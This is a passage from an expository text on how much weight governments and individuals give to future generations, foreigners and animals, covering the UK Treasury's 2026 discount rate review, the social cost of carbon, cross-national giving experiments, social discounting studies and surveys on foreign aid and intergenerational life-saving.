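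HM Treasury's discount rate was 3.5 percent until October 2026. The Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) lists its components. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended new ones.

| Part of the rate | Old rate | Review's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Inequality aversion × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
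| Chance of rare economic disasters | – | −0.5% |
| Rounding up to match bond yields and other evidence | – | 0.125% |
| Risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The old allowance for risk resembled the leak in foreign aid, because it covered the chance that a catastrophe would stop a benefit from arriving. Freeman and Groom kept the 1 percent but justified it differently, as a penalty for projects whose benefits are largest when the country is already doing well. The disaster term lowers the rate because a pound will do much more good if people in the future turn out to be poor.

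The Treasury announced the cut to 3 percent on 4 September 2026. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the cut was part of plans to boost investment and would give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". The manual changed on 28 October, the day of the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

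The rate falls because the review forecasts slower growth and allows for disasters, so it treats future people as likely to be poorer than the Treasury had assumed. Its figure for pure time preference is unchanged, and nothing in the calculation suggests that the cut reflects greater concern for future generations.

A lower rate also raises the present value of future costs. In September an opposition MP asked how the change would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments had not changed and were still worth £101 million a year in today's money. Only their present value had changed. Under the review's recommended rates, the present value of 99 equal yearly payments would be about 15 percent higher than under the old rates.

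### The weight inside the official rate

A pure time preference of 0.5 percent gives people living in 100 years about 0.61 times the weight of people living now. The old rules implied a similar weight. Under those rules, HM Treasury told officials to assess any project lasting more than 50 years a second time without pure time preference, citing Stern's view that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a policy irreversibly transfers wealth from the future to the present. A pound in 100 years counted as about 5.1 pence under the standard rates and 7.7 pence in the second assessment, so the standard rates gave welfare in 100 years about two-thirds of the weight of present welfare.

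Both figures are far higher than the weight that American aid implied for Ethiopians, but they apply mostly to future British people rather than foreigners. A Treasury can also write a generous weight into a manual without spending anything, whereas a donor government has to pay for its aid. Ministers can still reject a project that the manual favours.

The official weight on future generations is based on very little evidence about what the public wants. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that good estimates of society's pure time preference are scarce, and they kept the rate at 0.5 percent based on the best available evidence and expert opinion. An earlier review by the same economists and Michael Spackman found rates from 0 to 1 percent plausible, which would give welfare a century from now between about 37 and 100 percent of the weight of welfare today. Surveys that ask people to trade present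 lives for future ones, and games in which players can leave resources to later players, test public preferences more directly.

Freeman and Groom surveyed a wide range of stakeholders about how the government should discount. Most favoured a rate derived from social welfare over one derived from market returns, and they strongly supported lower rates for more distant benefits. The respondents had an interest in the subject, so their views don't measure how much ordinary citizens care.

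American guidance has left much more room for choice. In 2014, when Giglio and colleagues published their working paper, the US Office of Management and Budget recommended rates between 1 and 7 percent for regulations that affect later generations. It said that "for extremely long time periods no comparable private rates exist". A benefit 100 years away counts about 320 times as much at 1 percent as at 7 percent. By choosing a rate in that range, an agency could have justified or rejected almost any climate policy without stating how much weight it gave future generations.

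### Why official rates fall over time

The old British rate dropped from 3.5 percent to 3 percent after 30 years and to 2.5 percent after 75. The review recommends a rate that starts at 3 percent and drops to 2.5 percent after 30 years and to 2.25 percent after 75. Under this schedule, a pound in 100 years would count as 7.8 pence today instead of 5.1.

The decline comes from uncertainty about growth, not from a special concern for distant generations. Suppose the right rate for the whole next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. A benefit in 100 years then counts for either 1/2.7 or 1/868 of its value today. The average is about 1/5.4, which is what a constant rate of 1.7 percent would give. Over a single year, the same uncertainty gives a rate of almost 4 percent. Over long periods, the average depends mostly on the low rate, because a benefit discounted at the high rate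 is worth almost nothing.

Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the discount rate should fall. For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend that the government directly analyse how a project would affect people's welfare instead of using a standard rate, because small errors in the rate compound until they determine the answer.

Two exceptions come closer to valuing future lives themselves, rather than future money. The February 2026 guidance discounted health benefits at 1.5 percent, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable when people get richer. Under those rules, saving a life in 60 years counted for 44 percent as much as saving one now, while a pound in 60 years counted for 15 pence. Two-thirds of the 1.5 percent was the allowance for risk. According to the review, its proposal to replace this separate rate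 with a monetary value for health that rises over time would probably make little difference.

The review's other exception is for projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. It recommends a discount rate for these that starts at 1.5 percent. A benefit in 100 years would then count for about 1/2.9 as much as the same benefit today, compared with 1/13 for an ordinary project. Here too the weight on each person's welfare stays the same, and the higher value comes from helping people when they are worst off.

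### Carbon emissions and people abroad

Climate policy depends on how much weight a government gives to foreigners, as well as to future generations. Economists measure the harm from emissions by the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas warms the whole planet, so a government using this figure has to decide whether to count damage in other countries.

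Suppose a tonne of emissions will cause £1,000 of damage in 100 years, £20 of it in the country that emitted it.

| Discount rate | Counting damage at home | Counting damage worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £1.04 | £52 |
| 1% | £7.39 | £370 |

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 3 percent makes the figure seven times smaller. Giving foreigners a weight of zero makes it fifty times smaller. A government could set pure time preference to zero on ethical grounds and still ignore most of the people its emissions will harm.

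Counting damage worldwide doesn't give everyone equal weight either. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, losing a pound hurts someone with a twentieth of the average British income 20 times as much as it hurts someone with the average income. A calculation that simply adds up pounds treats the two losses as equal, so it gives the poorer person's wellbeing only 1/20 of the weight.

Freeman and Groom recommend that British officials routinely correct for income differences within the UK. With their inequality aversion of 1.25, a pound counts about 2.4 times as much for one person as for another with twice the income. If the government applied the same correction abroad, a pound lost by someone with a twentieth of the average British income would count about 42 times as much as a pound lost by the average Briton.

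## Experiments that put a price on generosity

Aid budgets and egg sales depend on more than how much people care about foreigners and hens. A government that gives little may expect its money to go missing, and a shopper who buys caged eggs may distrust the cage-free label. An experimenter can fix the cost of helping, guarantee that the help arrives, and change only the recipient. If people then give a compatriot $5 and a foreigner $4, neither waste nor prices can explain the difference.

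### Compatriots and foreigners

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player started with 10 units, worth 25 minutes' pay at the average wage in the player's country, and decided how many to give to a partner, who received double that amount and had the same choice. If both gave everything, each ended up with 20 units, and if both gave nothing, each kept 10. But whatever the partner did, a player earned more by giving less. Everyone made 12 decisions, each with a different partner, who was a compatriot, a foreigner from a named country or someone of unstated nationality.

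On average, players gave away about 41 percent of their units. They gave more to compatriots than to others in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. But it was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, and varied little between countries. Neither religiosity nor the rule of law predicted where it would be larger. Romano and colleagues compared gifts to foreigners with gifts to people of unstated nationality and concluded that players were favouring compatriots rather than punishing foreigners.

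Most of these choices were hypothetical, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers paid some randomly chosen players according to their decisions. Payment made no detectable difference to how much people gave or how strongly they favoured compatriots.

In *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023), Liu, Choi and colleagues ran a similar doubling game in the United States, China and four other Asian societies, with about a dollar of real money at stake in each decision. They sorted players by "global consciousness", which combines identification with all humanity and openness to other cultures.

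| Global consciousness | Share given to a compatriot | Share given to a foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 51% | 45% |
| Medium | 53% | 48% |
| High | 59% | 56% |

Even the players with the lowest scores gave foreigners 88 percent as much as they gave compatriots.

These gifts imply high welfare weights. Each unit a player gives away brings her partner two. If a unit is worth the same to both of them, she should give nothing when her weight on the partner is below 1/2, and everything when it is above. If she gives only part of her money, her weight must be exactly 1/2. Nobody can give more than 100 percent, so an average gift of 45 percent means that at least 45 percent of players gave something. On this assumption, those players put at least half as much weight on a foreigner as on themselves.

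Players may also have been reciprocating the generosity they expected from their partners. In the 42-nation study, players expected compatriots to give more than others would, and this expectation statistically accounts for about a fifth of the extra amount they gave compatriots.

A sharing game removes this motive, because the recipient has no decision to make. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues asked 6,182 people to divide experimental money between themselves and a person from each of 25 countries, including their own. Participants made six choices for every country, each from nine possible divisions, and the researchers paid out one decision per participant.

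Clemens and colleagues summarise the choices as an angle. Imagine that the possible divisions lie on a circle, with the chooser's payoff on the horizontal axis and the recipient's on the vertical. Someone with a weight of λ does best at the point where the tangent of the angle equals λ. She chooses 0° if she is indifferent to the recipient and 45° if she values both of them equally. The researchers count people as prosocial from 22° upwards, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.4. (The conversion is only approximate for the divisions actually on offer.)

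Almost 90 percent of participants shared more with compatriots than with people from other countries, according to *People like to share* (University of Cologne, *PNAS Nexus*, November 2025). They gave more to people from culturally similar countries and less to people from countries with which their own had a past or present conflict. Overall, participants were most generous to Kenyans and Ghanaians and least generous to Americans and Chinese people. Those in richer countries gave more to people from poorer ones, whereas the weights implied by aid budgets are lowest for the poorest countries.

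The 90 percent figure is hard to reconcile with a reanalysis of the 42-nation data in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024). It found that 48 percent of players gave more to compatriots, 32 percent gave more to foreigners and strangers, and 20 percent gave equally to both. Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Each player in that study met only four compatriots, so someone whose gifts varied at random would usually appear to favour one side. The 25-nation study collected many more choices from each person, which makes a slight preference easier to detect, and a count of people who favour compatriots includes those who do so only slightly. That study also showed people 25 nationalities one after another, which may have encouraged them to treat nationality as important.

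The 2024 paper also found that people compete harder against compatriots. In its main experiment, covering 51 countries, an attacker and a defender each had 10 units and decided how many to spend on a contest. If the attacker spent more, he took whatever the defender had left. Both attackers and defenders spent more when the opponent was a compatriot. In a British sample, the same people trusted compatriots with more money in one game and spent more on attacking them in another.

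A single weight cannot easily describe this behaviour, since anyone who cares more about compatriots should be less willing to take their money. Beliefs may partly explain it, because a player who expects a compatriot to fight hard has a reason to spend more on defence, however much she cares about him. But the result counts against the idea that people who are generous to compatriots must be hostile to foreigners.

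People also favour their own group when the groups have nothing to do with nationality. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, assigned 1,850 people to teams based on a colour identification task, then had them compete against the other team for a bonus. In later choices with real payoffs, the odds of picking the generous option were 4.6 times as high when the recipient was a teammate. At that ratio, someone who was generous to the other team 20 percent of the time would be generous to teammates about 53 percent of the time. Webcams recorded where participants looked. Participants examined the information more thoroughly when deciding about a teammate, but on average they did not give a larger share of their attention to the other person's payoff. Since newly formed teams produced this much favouritism, the smaller gap between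 compatriots and foreigners may come largely from labelling people on screen as one or the other.

### The hundredth-closest person

Nationality is a crude measure of closeness, because a compatriot can be a sister or a complete stranger. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, used a finer one. They asked people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. Participants then chose between some money for themselves and $75 for the Nth person on the list. The most they would give up fell with distance according to

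v = V ÷ (1 + kN),

where V is the amount the other person receives, v is the most the chooser will give up for it, and k measures how steeply generosity falls. If a dollar is worth the same to both people, dividing v by V gives the chooser's weight on person N, which is 1/(1 + kN).

Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011), in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, tested whether real money changes the result. They asked 40 students to bring the names and addresses of people on their lists. Half made hypothetical choices about a $30 gift. For each of the others, the experimenter picked one choice at random and posted a money order to the student or to the friend. The best-fitting k was 0.052 for hypothetical money and 0.065 for real money, a difference that was not statistically significant. With k at 0.052, the weight on the tenth-closest person is 1/(1 + 0.52), or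 0.66.

| Person on the list | Weight if k = 0.052 | Weight if k = 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10th | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 100th | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The students made choices only about people up to 20th place, so the last row extends the curve beyond their data. An earlier study that went up to the 100th person found a k of 0.05, which gives that person a weight of 1/6.

Other researchers have replicated the basic pattern many times. *Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, a meta-analysis, supports the hyperbolic curve and finds no evidence that using real money changes the results. Its average k is about 0.09 (assuming it uses natural logarithms), which would reduce the weight on the 100th person to about 0.1. People with flatter curves also tended to behave more prosocially in other ways, with a modest correlation of 0.23. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because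 other formulas fitted the choices of French and Chinese students better in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, which used real recipients.

Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, counted 43 groups of participants in studies like these, and 40 were made up of Americans or university students. They then adapted the task for villagers in Bangladesh and Indonesia, with stakes of half a day's to a full day's wage. American students gave less to people they were less close to, as in earlier studies. The recipient's need affected giving in all three places, and once the researchers accounted for it, social distance had no effect in the two rural samples.

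In Bangladesh, 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing to anybody, even when giving up half a kilogram of rice would have let someone they felt close to have five kilograms. By the stopping rule, their weight on that person was below 1/10, less than American students give to an acquaintance. But villagers told the researchers that people frown on gifts to someone who isn't in need, because such gifts signal superiority. Participants may therefore have refused out of politeness, which the formula would count as indifference.

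The curve also gives absurd results if we extend it to the whole world. With a k of 0.05, the eight-billionth person on the list would have a weight of 1/400 million. But in the doubling games, people gave unknown foreigners almost as much as they gave compatriots. People do not seem to rank strangers beyond a certain distance, so the formula fits their treatment of friends and acquaintances much better than their treatment of the rest of humanity.

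### Leaving something for the next group

People not yet born are distant from us both socially and in time. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of distance among 5,801 undergraduates in 12 countries in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*. Students who were more patient about their own money showed more concern for future generations, but generosity towards socially distant people predicted that concern more strongly. Discount rates from financial markets may therefore miss much of what determines how people feel about future generations. The study found a correlation among students and did not estimate how much weight they give future people.

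In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which groups had to take less for themselves to leave anything for later groups. Each group of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the members took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, all later groups got nothing.

When members decided individually, the pool was almost always destroyed, because a minority took far more than a sustainable share, although most members did not. When members instead voted and each received the median amount proposed, groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting failed when it bound only some of the members.

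A simple calculation shows why the vote made such a difference. Suppose that two-thirds of people want to take 10 units and the rest want 20. Without a vote, one member who takes 20 is enough to exhaust the pool, so a group of five preserves it only if all five want 10. The chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent. The median vote is 10 if at least three members want 10, which has a 79 percent chance. Voting would therefore preserve the pool six times as often, even though people's preferences stay the same.

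The destruction of the pool is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about their successors. A player who takes 10 units instead of 20 gives up 10, and if the other four do the same, she preserves at least 50 for the next group. If a next group is sure to follow, valuing its units at one-fifth of her own is enough to justify this. But if she expects somebody else to exhaust the pool, her sacrifice achieves nothing, and she may as well take 20 however much she values the next group. Donor governments without a treaty and shoppers without a ban on caged eggs face much the same problem. An obvious limitation of the game is that the "future generations" are living participants who play a little later.

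### Ten euros or a mouse

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports an experiment in which people chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, and the researchers paid for the care of those that participants spared. When people decided alone, about 46 percent took the money. Other participants bargained in a market, where a buyer and a seller could split €20 if they agreed to let a mouse die. In this market, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less when they faced a single buyer, and 76 percent did in a larger market.

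Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, because people trading in them took money to let a mouse die when many would have refused alone. However, traders had several rounds to make a deal, while people deciding alone chose once. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2023) replicated the difference but attributed it to the repetition rather than to trading. How bad it was to take the money is also debatable. The mice would all have been killed without the experiment, so a participant who took €10 was declining to save one.

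The individual choice is more useful than the market for estimating a welfare weight. The 54 percent who refused the money valued the mouse's life at €10 or more, and the rest valued it at less. This is consistent with the evidence from egg sales, since someone could give up €10 for a mouse and still refuse to pay $34 to give a hen a better year. It is harder to reconcile with meat-eating, where a few dollars' worth of inconvenience could spare a chicken, although shoppers may doubt that their choice makes a difference. As with hens, there is no agreed way to convert the price into a weight.

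### Why the weights are so much higher than in budgets

American aid in the late 1990s implied a weight of about 1/2,000 on an Ethiopian, without allowing for waste. Many players in the doubling games acted as if they gave foreigners a weight of at least 1/2, a thousand times as much.

Hardly anyone gives as much as the second figure implies. On the logarithmic curve, a donor who assigned a weight of 1/2 to people living on $1,000 would keep giving until her income was only twice theirs. If she earned $50,000 and all the money reached them, she would keep $2,000 and give away 96 percent.

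Small stakes explain much of the difference. A player with 25 minutes' pay to divide can follow a rule such as "share equally" at almost no cost. Locey and colleagues note that an even split is often the most common choice when people simply divide money with someone. In one study they describe, about 75 percent of participants split $50 evenly. An even split costs $25 in the laboratory, but it would cost someone half her salary if she applied the same rule to her income. The money is also a windfall, and people seem to share windfalls more readily than earnings. Under the stopping rule, a player in the doubling game should give everything or nothing, because a few units hardly change what the next one is worth to her. Partial gifts therefore suggest that many players were following a norm instead of weighing anyone's welfare.

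Being observed seems to matter less, at least when the observers are strangers online. In the 42-nation study, the researchers published half of the decisions under a pseudonym. In a pilot, publication raised the average gift from 4.27 to 4.62 units out of 10. Players who chose in private still knew that the researchers would see their answers, which could have made them more generous. But when Tiokhin and colleagues used screens to hide people's choices from the experimenter, 39 of their 40 American students still gave something. Reputation probably has a larger effect where people know one another. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* found that reputation was decisive in promoting trust and cooperation.

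Players in the laboratory also face no other demands on the money. Each has only one partner and no rent to pay out of her 10 units. A gift of 41 percent of the stake is about ten minutes' pay, so a player who gave that much to 48 strangers a day would give away roughly everything she earned in an eight-hour shift. Someone who shares with one stranger in the laboratory can therefore ignore most of the world's strangers without being a hypocrite.

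For these reasons, the amount a person gives in a game is a poor guide to what she would do with her income or her vote. Comparisons between recipients are more reliable, because the stakes and the audience stay the same when the recipient changes. They suggest that, with everything else equal, people making small gifts give foreigners only a few percentage points less than compatriots. Unless people become much more partial to compatriots when the sums are large, favouritism alone cannot explain why rich countries spend about a quarter of one percent of their income on aid. Part of the explanation must be that a budget differs from a game. The money is not a windfall, hundreds of millions of people are in need, and voters at home want to spend it on other things.

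## Surveys: whom people say they care about

Pollsters can ask about people and animals that would be hard to include in an experimental game, such as a stranger anywhere on Earth or a child who will be born in 2126. They can also reach a cross-section of whole countries instead of students and online volunteers. But respondents give nothing up when they answer, so each finding depends on how the researchers worded the question and whether they checked that people meant what they said.

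### Dividing a thousand dollars

The Global Universalism Survey is the largest study of how people rank strangers. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports the answers of about 64,000 people in 60 countries that contain 85 percent of the world's population. Interviewers, mostly by telephone, asked them to imagine that they had $1,000, or a sum scaled to their country's income, and had to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living.

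In two of the questions, one recipient was close to the respondent in some way, such as a relative, a neighbour or someone of the same religion, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In a third, the recipients were a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world. Respondents could not keep any of the money, so their answers show how they rank the recipients but not how generous they are.

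About 26 percent of people split the money equally every time, while 17 percent gave the more distant person a fifth of it or less. The distant person's average share ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. It was slightly lower in richer countries, with a correlation of −0.24 between the share and the logarithm of income per head. This pattern comes entirely from the questions about people within the country. When the choice was between compatriots and foreigners, the share was almost unrelated to income, with a correlation of −0.01.

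On that question, the foreigner received 37.5 percent on average across countries. Cappelen and colleagues convert such splits into relative weights by assuming the recipients have nothing else to live on. If well-being rises with the logarithm of money, someone who gives the foreigner $375 and the compatriot $625 weights the foreigner 375/625, or 0.6, times as much as the compatriot.

The implied weight rises from 0.6 to 0.99 if each recipient already has an income of $20,000 a year. After the gifts, the compatriot has $20,625 and the foreigner $20,375, so another dollar is worth almost the same to both. In that case, a respondent whose weight was 0.6 would give the compatriot everything. Half of the decisions were equal splits, which suggests that people were looking for a fair way to divide the money and hardly thought about what the recipients would end up with. The shares are therefore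 better for comparing groups of people than for calculating a weight.

Many respondents seem to think that favouring people closer to them is right. Interviewers asked half of them to do what was morally right, and this lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, from about 63 percent. Telling people that both recipients were equally good had no detectable effect.

Some respondents probably mixed up the recipients. In 11 percent of decisions, people gave more to the more distant person, and those who did so by the widest margins were less likely to say that they had recently helped a stranger, the opposite of the pattern among everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these respondents had swapped the two recipients by mistake, and reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of respondents. This correction could lower the average share for distant people by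 several percentage points, but most of the paper's comparisons are similar without it.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, object that questions like these fail to separate nationality from money. They mainly criticise an earlier survey that told Americans to assume all the recipients had the same income. The same income buys far more in Ethiopia than in the United States, and $20,000 a year makes someone poor in America but rich in Uganda. A respondent who favours the American may just think the American is worse off. Or she may try to imagine a foreigner with an American income and picture someone from another rich country, such as Canada.

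This objection applies only partly to the 60-country survey, which specified that the recipients had the same standard of living. But it did not mention their social standing, and $375 buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. That difference could bias the answers either way, because someone who wanted both recipients to benefit equally would send less to the poor country, while someone who wanted to do the most good would send more.

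Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also point out that the "stranger" may belong to the closer group. About 70 percent of Americans are Christian, so an American who chooses between a fellow Christian and a random American is often choosing between two Christians. This overlap is small for the question about foreigners, except in China and India, which each have about a sixth of the world's people. In those countries, the overlap should make people split more equally, so it cannot explain why they rank among the least universalist. It is still unclear whether better wording would change the results.

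### What people think aid costs

In polls, Americans typically say that foreign aid should take about ten times the share of the federal budget that it does, but about half the share they think it does, so their answers can be read as support for either an increase or a cut. Goldberg and Woodworth (2026), in *Budgetary Illusions*, reviewed several decades of surveys and found that people typically guess that aid takes 20 to 25 percent of the budget, when it has taken about 1 percent or less. When pollsters asked how much it should take, the typical answer was about 10 percent. That series stops in 2010, but the Program for Public Consultation's *Foreign Aid 2025* (2025) found similar results, with most respondents guessing at least 20 percent and wanting at least 10.

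Ten percent of the budget would be about 2.4 percent of national income, more than twice the share that Norway gives. But it is far less than people believe they are paying now, so their answer can also be read as support for a large cut.

Pollsters can test whether people really want to spend 10 percent of the budget on aid by telling them how much it actually gets. In February 2025, KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,322 American adults, who guessed on average that aid took 26 percent of the budget. At first, 58 percent said that the country was spending too much on aid and 11 percent said too little. After hearing that aid took about 1 percent, 34 percent still said too much and 28 percent said too little. If most people really wanted 10 percent, most should have said "too little" after hearing the true figure.

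The guesses may also reflect trouble with percentages more than any opinion about foreigners, since Goldberg and Woodworth found that Americans overestimate most kinds of federal spending. Correcting the figure now changes the minds of fewer Republicans than Democrats. Among people who had first said that aid was too high, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to keep that view after the correction in 2000. By 2025, 62 percent of the Republicans kept it, compared with 34 percent of the Democrats.

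Many Americans still overestimated aid spending after a year of news about aid cuts. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026), 35 percent of respondents thought that aid had taken at least a fifth of the budget before the cuts, and only 31 percent guessed less than 5 percent. Shalal (2026) reported for Reuters that support for aid in this poll rose from 54 to 70 percent after voters heard aid's true share of the budget and a briefing on what aid had accomplished. Voters heard both together, so the rise can't be attributed to the budget figure alone.

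People in other donor countries also overestimate how much foreign aid their governments give. Kaufmann, McGuirk and Vicente, in *Foreign Aid Preferences and Perceptions in Donor Countries*, used surveys of almost 90,000 people in 24 countries from 2005 to 2008. Governments gave 0.37 percent of national income on average. Respondents thought their governments gave 2.65 percent and wanted them to give 3.14 percent.

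Kaufmann and colleagues adjust for the mistake by assuming that what people have in mind is a proportional change. Applied to these averages, the adjustment gives

0.37 × 3.14 ÷ 2.65 = 0.44 percent.

(Their own index uses each country's median answer.) On this reading, the public wanted somewhat more aid than governments were giving, but still well under the 0.7 percent target. Aid budgets would then reflect public opinion more closely than the raw answers suggest.

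People sound more generous when surveys reach beyond the usual American samples and tell respondents how much their governments spend on aid, though they attach conditions. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, gave people in the United States and four European countries this information. About 62 percent wanted aid to increase and fewer than 16 percent wanted it cut, but only 17 percent wanted an increase without conditions. Among those who wanted a conditional increase, 73 percent said they would have to be sure the money reached people in need, which was O'Neill's worry, and 48 percent wanted other rich countries to pay more too, which would limit free riding.

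### Taxes that would cross borders

Fabre and colleagues also tested support for a Global Climate Scheme, in which governments would cap the world's carbon emissions, auction permits to polluting companies, and use the revenue to pay every adult on Earth the same basic income. Most people in rich countries would lose more through higher prices than they received. The researchers told respondents how much they stood to lose and quizzed them to check that they understood. Even so, 54 percent of Americans supported the scheme, as did 76 percent of people in France, Germany, Spain and Britain.

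Respondents might have said yes only to look good, so the researchers hid individual answers with a list experiment. One random group read a list of policies and reported how many they supported, without saying which. Another group did the same with the climate scheme added to the list. If the second group supports 0.6 more policies on average, about 60 percent of people must support the scheme. The estimate was 62 percent, compared with 65 percent when the researchers asked directly, a difference that chance could easily explain.

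They then asked people to sign a petition whose results would go to the office of their president or prime minister. This did not significantly change support in the United States, but lowered it by 7 points in Europe, to 69 percent. Political debate may reduce support more. Among Americans, support dropped by 11 points, to about half, when people read three arguments for the scheme and six against it before answering.

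These checks make outright insincerity unlikely, but they do not show that respondents were thinking of poor foreigners. When the researchers asked people to describe the scheme's advantages and drawbacks in their own words, about a quarter of the answers mentioned the environment and only about a tenth mentioned poverty. A small lottery gives more direct evidence, because respondents decided in advance whether the $100 would go to them or to charity if they won, and the money was real. People were as willing to donate to poor Africans as to poor compatriots, except Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or had not voted.

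*Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) extended this work to 12,001 people in eleven rich countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It found 64 percent acceptance of one proposal, which would take 5 percent of the world's income from the richest 3 percent of people and spend it on reducing poverty in poorer countries.

That acceptance figure leaves out everyone who answered "indifferent", so a policy that 40 percent of people support, 25 percent oppose and 35 percent don't mind has 62 percent acceptance without majority support. The tax would also start at incomes of $80,000, so most respondents could support it without expecting to pay. In another exercise in the survey, which avoids this second problem, respondents designed their own redistribution of the world's income. Nearly half chose one that would make them poorer, while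 fewer than 10 percent chose one that would make them richer.

People may endorse such plans because they are sure the plans will never happen. To test this, Fabre told a random half of the sample about steps that governments had already taken, such as a planned levy on shipping. The share who thought large international transfers were likely rose by 7 percentage points, from 33 percent. If people had supported the policies only because they seemed unlikely, support should have fallen, but it rose slightly. This was a mild test, since reading about a shipping levy is very different from having to pay a tax.

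People seem to care about poverty abroad when somebody raises it, but rarely think about it otherwise. At the start of Fabre's survey, before respondents could guess the topic, they wrote about their concerns and wishes, most often the cost of living. Hardly anyone named global inequality as a neglected issue. Respondents also divided the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, and gave an average of 17.5 percent to public services in low-income countries, a little less than an equal share.

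Support is much lower when a question mentions the respondent's own taxes. In Global Nation's *Global Solidarity in 2025* (2025), only 31 percent agreed that "my taxes should go towards solving global problems", fewer than in 2024, and agreement fell most in high-income households. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) found that support for international cooperation recovered the next year, in a poll of 22,000 people in 31 countries. The 31 percent is hard to compare with Fabre's figures because respondents were not told what policy their taxes would fund or that anyone else would pay.

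### Lives now and lives in a century

Surveys about future people can ask about lives instead of money. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991, offering them a choice between two pollution programmes with the same cost. One would save 100 people now and the other, for example, 200 people in 25 years. By varying the number of future lives and the delay, they estimated that the median respondent considered one life today equal to 6 lives in 25 years, 11 in 50 years and about 45 in 100 years.

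Treating one life now as equal to six lives in 25 years implies a yearly discount rate of 7.4 percent, and treating it as equal to 45 lives in 100 years implies 3.9 percent. Over five years, the rate was about 17 percent. So people discount at a lower yearly rate over longer periods. If they applied the 25-year rate for a century, one life now would equal about 1,300 lives then (6 × 6 × 6 × 6) instead of 45.

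At face value, the median American in this survey gave people living in 100 years a weight of about 1/45, compared with 0.61 under the British Treasury's rate of pure time preference. Economic growth cannot explain the discount, because the question was about lives, not money.

When Cropper and colleagues asked respondents who always chose the present why they did, some gave other reasons. Among those asked about delays of 25 and 50 years, 31 percent said that technology would save the future victims anyway, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. These respondents doubted that the programme would make a difference, much as a donor might doubt that her money will arrive. If a respondent thinks that only one in ten of the future victims would need the programme, she expects it to save 4.5 lives rather than the stated 45. Her weight on a future life is then about 1/4.5, and her discount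 rate is 1.5 percent a year. Another 32 percent said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like indifference to the future.

Answers also varied widely around the median. Forty-seven percent of respondents chose to save 100 lives now rather than 7,000 in a century. About 10 percent preferred a programme that saved lives in the future even when it saved fewer people, and many of them spoke of a responsibility to later generations. Parents with children at home gave less weight than others to lives saved 25 or more years ahead. Cropper and colleagues suggest that these parents wanted to protect their children while the children were still young.

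The question affected regulation at the time. Resources for the Future, the institute where some of the researchers worked, explained in 1992 that the US Environmental Protection Agency had discounted the costs of its asbestos rules but counted every life saved equally, whenever it was saved. A federal appeals court overturned the rules in 1991, partly for that reason.

Writing the survey's rates into law would be a mistake, because they depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Later research tested several versions of such questions on 401 people, and many of the versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Some wordings remind people that the future is uncertain. A respondent choosing which of two programmes to fund may wonder what medicine will be able to do in 2090, but if asked whether a death next year is worse than a death in a hundred years, she can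 call them equally bad without predicting anything.

Cropper and colleagues also found that people who were impatient about money discounted future lives more heavily. Among the students in 12 countries described earlier, patience about money mattered less than generosity towards socially distant people.

### Drawing the moral circle

A person's moral circle, as psychologists use the term, is the set of beings whose interests she thinks matter morally. *Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale to measure its size. Respondents place each of 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals, plants and natural places, in the inner circle of moral concern (3 points), in the outer circle (2), on the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0), so the total runs from 0 to 90.

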